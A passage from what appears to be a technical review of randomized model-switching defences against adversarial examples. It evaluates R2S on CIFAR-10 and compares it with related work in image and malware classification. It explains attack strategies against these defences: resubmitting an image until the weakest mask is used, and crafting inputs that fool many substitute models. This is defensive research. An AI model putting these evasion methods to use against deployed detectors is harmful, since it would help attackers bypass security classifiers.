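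The results at 12/255 do not narrow this range. R2S kept 49.77 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 12/255, about two points less than at 8/255. This drop is even smaller than the unexplained five-point drop for single networks.

### Repeated queries

All these figures assume that the attacker gets one try per image. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. A random classifier that is right with probability $p$ on each try is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. Repetition does not help against a fixed classifier, which gives the same answer every time.

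Suppose an adversarial image fools only one of the six masks. R2S has a 5/6 chance, or 83 percent, of classifying it correctly on each try. The chance that it is right every time falls to 40 percent after five tries, 16 percent after ten and 3 percent after twenty. The attacker can submit the same image each time and only needs to see the predicted class.

If an attacker can try enough times, R2S is no more robust than its weakest mask. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 ticket with 20 percent of its weights has 42.55 percent accuracy. An attacker could make adversarial images for that mask and resubmit each one until R2S uses the mask. R2S's accuracy would then be almost four points below the dense network's, and it could fall further if the attacker chose the most vulnerable mask for each image. R2S therefore makes most sense where a failed attempt sets the attacker back, for example by getting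 them blocked.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible. They fixed the random choices in three other defences and found that they kept most of their robustness. One of these, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. Its robust accuracy was 88 percent with fresh noise, 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 percent when it alternated between two fixed patterns.

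R2S depends more on the random choice. If it always used the same mask, it would be an ordinary scratch ticket and lose its advantage. If a fixed rule chose the mask based on the image, an attacker could not resubmit the same image to get a different mask, but an attacker who knew the rule could work out the mask in advance.

### Later tests of random switching

Peng and colleagues also reported results for R2S in 2022, but only with EOT. Accuracy was 57.6 percent for ResNet-18 and 64.7 percent for WideResNet-32, nearly the same as Fu and colleagues found. The natural accuracies for R2S match in the two papers to two decimal places, so Peng and colleagues may have reused the earlier results instead of running the defence themselves.

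Peng and colleagues' own variant draws on 40 scratch tickets from four architectures. For each image, it randomly selects some of the architectures and one or two tickets from each, then combines their outputs. It reached 87.01 percent natural accuracy and 67.72 percent under EOT. Combining several tickets probably explains part of its higher natural accuracy compared with R2S, but also takes more computation. They did not test either defence with AutoAttack or ARC.

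Nobody appears to have published an independent test of R2S with a stronger attack on the whole set, so its gain remains unconfirmed. Fu and colleagues' own attacks are not enough to confirm it, because *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. One was an ensemble of networks with different numerical precisions, although it did not switch between them at random. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes random switching between precisions, also on the grounds that attacks transfer poorly.

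Switching has also performed badly in malware detection. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested several defences that change models over time. Attackers who did not know about the switching still achieved high evasion rates. The most effective attack trained several different substitute models and used only adversarial programs that fooled enough of them. Programs have different constraints from images, but the method shows how an attacker can look for weaknesses that many models share.

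The closest comparison for R2S is switching between individually robust networks. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained four ResNet-18s from different random weights. Switching randomly among them gave 51.43 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ARC attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 48.72 percent for one network. Training each new network on attacks against the whole set so far raised this to 52.13 percent. Their 2022 study found that switching between eight ResNet-20s gained less than three percentage points under L2 attacks.

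These results suggest that switching can give a real gain of about three points, far less than the 14 points in the main R2S test. Running ARC on the six masks would show whether R2S gains more or less than that.
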